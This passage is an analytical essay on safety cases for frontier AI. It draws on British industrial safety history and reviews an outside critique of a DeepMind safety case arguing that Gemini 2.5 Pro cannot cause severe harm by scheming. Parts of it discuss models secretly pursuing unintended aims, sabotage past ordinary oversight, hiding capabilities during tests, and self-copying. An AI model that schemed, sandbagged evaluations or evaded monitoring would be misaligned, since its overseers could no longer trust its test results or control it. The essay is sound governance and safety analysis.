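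The charge fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well. They write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", though these include use inside the company, and add that others could adapt the framework to training decisions. It fits Buhl and colleagues less well, because they describe how a developer could use an early draft of the safety case to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. The critique acknowledges this passage but describes it as brief. AISI's 2024 definition covers "a particular training or deployment context", so its researchers had included training from the beginning.

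Feakins and colleagues also criticise the 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues. They object to its idea of a separate "pretraining safety case" because it would divide a process whose stages affect one another, and they think the paper implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. In the summary of that work, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a safety case closer to what the critics want, which the developer updates throughout development. An engineering team could consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank.

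British practice partly supports the critics. By the 1970s, the nuclear industry was writing safety reports before construction. But many of the best-known safety cases, including the Nimrod's and most of the early offshore ones, were written for systems that already existed. The critics compare AI research with good practice as safety engineers describe it, which is a stricter standard than these industries often met.

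Recent events at OpenAI make the argument about training more pressing. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models would behave as intended. A safety case that only supported a public release would come too late for a decision like this. OpenAI published its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the following month.

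#### Hard standards and risk cases

Feakins and colleagues reject a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety cases into "hard standards" where possible. They call such standards rigid and static, and argue that a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a company that promises to secure a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if the model becomes able to survive and copy itself on the internet. The promise rests on a short argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if its weights are secure and it is well monitored.

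The recommendation is closer to British practice than the critics suggest. Offshore law kept some detailed rules alongside safety cases, such as the one on emergency shutdown valves. Buhl and colleagues similarly propose that regulators could use safety cases for the newest AI systems, learn which precautions work, and later require those precautions of other systems with similar capabilities. The critique does not discuss this proposal. The main danger is that a rule might stay in force after the argument for it has stopped being true, so recording that argument would help.

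The dispute over risk cases is partly about the term itself. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and they cite Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash. Feakins and colleagues object that this revives an idea the Ministry of Defence had rejected, and that the risk case was meant to replace the safety case, not accompany it. Clymer and colleagues do not mention the rejection. Feakins and colleagues add that the International AI Safety Report has since cited the recommendation.

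But the two risk cases differ. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to write a single short account of the risks. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to argue against the developer, as if the AI system were on trial. The regulator would hear several rounds of argument from both sides before deciding. It could also pay for the outside work, so that at least as much expert effort went into finding risks as into arguing for safety.

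The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against this proposal. Haddon-Cave's review is not much of a precedent for it either, though he and Leveson had both complained that people arguing for safety miss dangers. In the offshore regime, the regulator challenges the operator's case, and no second team writes an opposing one. Clymer and colleagues would do better to present their idea as a new response to an old problem and give it a different name.

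### Whether AI needs its own methods

AISI had explained why it was departing from older practice in a 2024 post, two years before the critique. It wrote that frontier AI is more uncertain than the industries that already use safety cases, because it has little established theory and practice. Researchers disagree about whether capable models will try to evade safety measures and whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anyone writing a safety case would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody has done.

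For this reason AISI proposed "sketches", incomplete safety cases that show which arguments and evidence a full one might need. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how AISI's alignment team uses sketches to divide a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that researchers can study in parallel. A sketch can be useful for this even if its conclusion is unsupported, but a company would make a serious mistake if it treated it as permission to release a model.

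Tests of AI also have an unusual weakness, because a capable model, unlike a valve, might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train a model specifically to perform dangerous-looking but harmless tasks before concluding that it cannot do them. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases for more advanced models will need evidence from inside the model, which researchers do not yet know how to interpret reliably.

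Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI, and that mathematical proof in particular will be hard to apply to such complex systems. They still recommend the basic steps of identifying hazards, reducing risks and recording the risks that remain. A log of known hazards and the person responsible for each is no less useful when the technology is new.

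One of their suggestions shows how hard it can be to transfer a method. They observe that the severity of human extinction could seem infinite, which would make even a tiny probability unacceptable, and propose the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" to avoid this problem. But that test compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, and the developer would never be allowed to stop adding precautions. To use the test, someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

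Habli and colleagues at York also point out that the work on frontier AI is mostly about what a model can do, without a specific setting in mind. Traditional safety cases cover a system used for a particular purpose in a particular place. The same AI model might help to diagnose patients or write software for a bank, and it could cause different harms in each setting. A longer list of tests would not resolve this concern. It is compatible with the complaint about deployment, since a company can concentrate on the moment of release and still say little about where people will use the model.

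Some AI safety researchers doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, fears "bad epistemic effects" on researchers who have to argue that a model is safe, which is essentially Leveson's point about confirmation bias. He also expects safety cases to have little influence on companies, especially the less responsible ones. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is good advice, but the Nimrod team also had a list of hazards and still assumed the aircraft was safe.

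### An outside review of one safety case

In April 2026, outside reviewers from a British university and two AI governance and safety organisations published a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, to look for reasons to doubt the safety case.

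The safety case concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

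If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. The reviewers focused on the first, because good test results would provide little reassurance if a model could cause severe harm without being stealthy. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no detailed evidence for this and called it an intuitive analogy.

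They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change passed through the ordinary controls without anyone having to be stealthy.

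CrowdStrike is the better example. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both events were also accidents, whereas a model with harmful goals might behave suspiciously in other ways, which could give its overseers a better chance of catching it. The examples still weaken DeepMind's first step, since they show that ordinary oversight can miss one disastrous change.

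#### What the case left out

The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they could not tell what the safety case covered. It did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included the tools and software connected to it. It applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

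The case also did not explain what would make it expire. DeepMind's policy lets the company assume that new models remain below a danger threshold until its next regular round of tests. The reviewers point out that the company is meanwhile trying to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the safety case, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. At Flixborough, engineers changed the plant without working out how the change affected its safety. An AI company changes its product continually, so it has even more reason to state when an old safety argument stops applying.

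The closest work that the reviewers of the DeepMind case know of is by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers had less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not receive the analysis of hazards and risks that they would expect to see behind a safety case in another industry.

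DeepMind had published its argument, which gave these reviewers one advantage over outsiders who want to examine British offshore safety. Anyone can now read both the argument and the objections to it.

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research. The reviewers found no answer in the company's safety framework or its published description of the model. They recommend that future reviewers ask, before they begin, what decision a safety case is meant to support. In the offshore industry, regulations specify that decision in advance.

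## When a selective history weakens an argument

An AI paper that summarizes fifty years of British safety law in a few paragraphs has to leave most of it out. Historians have argued for a century about when such selection becomes a fault. Their arguments help distinguish the gaps in the standard account that matter for AI policy from those that matter only to historians.

### Whig history

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who told the English past as a struggle between the friends and enemies of progress. The Whigs were the party associated with Parliament's power over the Crown, and Butterfield thought historians who took their side produced "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". He wanted historians to destroy imagined likenesses between past and present. His examples included Magna Carta,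 the 1215 charter that many people read as a founding text of modern liberty. He called it a feudal document from a feudal setting, with different implications from those readers had taken for granted.

Similarly, the standard account presents detailed rules as the problem and Lord Cullen as the person who solved it, and it ends with the regime Britain has now. A reader who knows only this version would struggle to understand why the Sea Gem inquiry recommended a statutory code, or why Britain's railways stopped using safety cases in 2006.

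William Cronon (2012), then president of the American Historical Association, partly defended whig history. He pointed out that Butterfield himself thought history became "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged", and nobody can write history without abridging it. Butterfield also used "whig" so loosely that it could cover any account of something improving over time. One of his own best-known books traced the origins of modern science from 1300 to 1800. Cronon thinks a short history of progress can avoid the worst faults if the historian treats both sides fairly and shows that events could have gone differently.

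A short history of safety cases can be accurate. A writer could say, for example, that British nuclear inspectors were reviewing written safety submissions by the 1970s, that hazardous sites on land had to produce safety reports from 1984, and that after Piper Alpha the law required offshore operators to get their safety cases accepted. This summary omits nearly everything in the record, but the order of events is right and it includes no claim that these measures worked.

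### A usable past

In 1918 the literary critic Van Wyck Brooks called on his fellow Americans to create a "usable past". Olick (2007), in *From Usable Pasts to the Return of the Repressed*, explains that Brooks thought American culture lacked an obvious tradition to hold it together, so someone had to construct one. Brooks was open about being selective, and The Hedgehog Review's *The Use and Abuse of History* quotes his view that the spiritual past "yields only what we are able to look for in it".

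The same article recalls that the historian C. Vann Woodward warned his colleagues in 1969 against using history as an instrument of political action. In *A usable past*, the historian H. W. Brands asks whether a past can be useful if it isn't true. An untrue past can help to persuade people, and a novelist might write better for believing in a partly invented tradition. But a government that copies a safety law needs an accurate history, because the law's effect in its new setting depends on what the law really did and why.

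Selection is still unavoidable in policy, and often sensible. A committee drafting rules for AI has good reason to read about oil platforms and very little reason to read Britain's old safety rules for making felt hats, so it would be unfair to accuse it of distorting history for omitting the latter.

Brooks's selection was also less flattering than his phrase suggests. According to *Usable pasts* (2024), a close reading of the essay, he wanted Americans to study how particular writers had failed, and asked why Ambrose Bierce had gone wrong. He hoped writers would be less isolated if they knew what obstacles others had met. People who recommend safety cases for AI could build a similar usable past from the Nimrod crash and Ladbroke Grove. An AI company would probably learn more from how an expensive safety case missed a fire hazard than from knowing that oil companies write them.

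### Likenesses and differences

Political scientist Richard Neustadt and historian Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on using history in government. According to the online magazine The Good Men Project, they assumed that policymakers would draw on historical analogies whatever anyone advised, and tried to help them do it better. Their *Thinking in time* (1986) recommends listing the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before drawing a lesson. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) explains that the next step is to work out what those similarities and differences imply, ideally for several past cases.

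Neustadt and May also wanted officials to look into the history of a problem. In 1979 American officials learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and took it for a new provocation. In fact, the brigade had been there since 1962. The uproar damaged a nuclear arms treaty then before the Senate. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May thought the administration could have avoided the episode if anyone senior had asked when the unit arrived.

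Such advice is hard to follow under pressure. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. He concluded that analogies had shaped officials' choices and were not just used to justify decisions already made. Officials tended to choose an analogy for its superficial similarities and to keep it even after colleagues pointed out important differences. Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had pushed back an invasion. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation, thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a closer parallel, but he could not persuade them.

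Open debate does not reliably solve the problem. In a talk reported in *Reasoning from Historical Analogies* (2010), the historian Margaret MacMillan said that officials in the Kennedy administration argued vigorously about which analogy fitted Vietnam and still used the wrong one.

Analogies can also build on one another. FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, describes how comparisons with the First World War shaped the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s. Those wars then influenced the response to Libya in 2011. By that stage, officials may be relying on a lesson someone else drew, without going back to the events. The mistaken 1965 date for the first safety cases has spread similarly.

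### From nuclear weapons to nuclear power

Writers on AI governance have had to revise their own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept several objections to it. Nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, and critics say AI has none of these. For example, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it.

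Kierans and colleagues therefore choose civil nuclear power, where an accident could also cause more harm than the industry could pay for. They concede that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe are less clear for AI. They also include a failure in their history, citing research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance concealed the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

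Another of their precedents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is less convincing. The Act capped the liability of American nuclear operators, and Kierans and colleagues say it shows how a cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already required American reactors to have a federal licence. Operators had to satisfy the licensing authority with or without a cap, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what companies would do voluntarily.

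Kierans and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how closely liability rules for AI should follow those of other dangerous industries. Some people think existing controls need only minor changes. Others have found that aviation and medical tools reveal hazards in AI systems, but that developers must add continuous monitoring after release. A third group, which Kierans and colleagues side with, would match each legal tool to the type of harm it handles best and borrow from finance, nuclear energy and other fields as needed. This position seems the most careful, but it requires a writer to know why each borrowed tool worked in its original industry.

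### The argument from precedent

Feakins, Habli and Morgan set out the reasoning they find in the two founding AI papers as a short argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*:

1. People have used safety cases in safety-critical settings.
2. Those settings provide useful techniques that can be translated to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, people should use safety cases to assure frontier AI systems.

They add the condition that AI researchers must carry over some of these techniques, and think the researchers intend to but have not yet done enough.

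Suppose an AI company fully met the standard for a safety case, with a log of hazards, a well-constructed argument and updates throughout the life of each model. The argument for using safety cases in AI governance would still lack the premise that they worked in older industries because of features that AI governance would also have. This premise combines a claim about results, a claim about causes and a prediction about AI, and each could be false even if the others were true.

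Without the missing premise, the history shows only that people use safety cases. That is weak evidence in their favour, since companies and governments have some reason to abandon an expensive method that achieves nothing. But the six British industries that Clymer and colleagues count are not six independent tests, because industries learn from one another. Cullen, for example, took the onshore safety report as his model. An idea that looks sensible can spread this way before anyone has measured its effect.

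Boeing relied on a precedent of this kind for a subsystem in its 737 MAX. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the company argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem had worked in the tanker, but that version compared readings from two sensors, which helped to make it safe, while the airliner's version acted on only one. Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and after fatal crashes the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

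Kroll and colleagues themselves use history to argue that AI is less novel than many safety researchers assume. They find that rushed work, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news preceded disasters in other fields, and they see the same conditions in the technology industry. The warning is useful, but a history made up of disasters is also selective, as accident inquiries are.

### A test for omissions

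A reasonable way to test whether an omission matters to an argument is to write out the premises and conclusion, add the missing fact, and check whether the conclusion is still as well supported. The result depends on the conclusion, so the same omission can be harmless in one paper and serious in another.

Omitting the nuclear origin of safety cases is fairly harmless. Writing that Cullen introduced them after Piper Alpha dates them too late, but correcting the date barely weakens the conclusion that AI developers should have to argue that their systems are safe. The correction may even support that conclusion, because it adds another industry and shows that an operator can have its own reasons for wanting a written argument. It does weaken the narrower claim that safety cases arose because detailed rules had failed, since the nuclear pre-construction report apparently came out of a dispute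 over a boiler design.

Omitting the regulator's power to refuse a safety case is more serious, because that power may be part of why safety cases worked. HSE accepted many of the first offshore cases only after operators committed to major improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regime halved the rate of major accidents, and that three-quarters of this reduction came from changes operators made to get their cases accepted. An industry that copied the documents without the regulator would then reduce its accident rate by only an eighth, even if everything else carried over.

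HSE refused none of the safety cases for existing installations, but its power to refuse may still have mattered, because operators who expected a refusal could have fixed the problems first. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing these installations with chemical sites on land, which apparently did not need HSE to accept their safety reports. If those sites made equally large improvements while writing their reports, the power to refuse would look less important. Researchers would have to allow for the different dangers on land and for HSE's other powers to stop unsafe work.

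Including this fact weakens any argument that uses the offshore record to support safety cases that AI companies write for their own boards. It does not weaken an argument for the licensing arrangement that Buhl and colleagues describe, in which a regulator must approve the safety case. AISI's 2024 post is also unaffected, because it does not argue from the history of other industries.

The test is less reliable when authors already like the conclusion, because they may decide too easily that a missing fact makes no difference, as Johnson's advisers did with the differences between Korea and Vietnam. Someone who opposes the proposal should therefore choose some of the facts to restore.

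Several small omissions can also add up to a large one. Suppose a writer gives safety cases all the credit for an improvement in offshore safety, but the 1989 rule on shutdown valves, the larger inspectorate and the companies' own alarm after Piper Alpha each account for a fifth of it. These shares are invented and assume that the causes can be separated. Adding back one omitted cause still leaves safety cases with up to four-fifths of the credit, which might not change anyone's mind, but adding back all three leaves safety cases with two-fifths at most.
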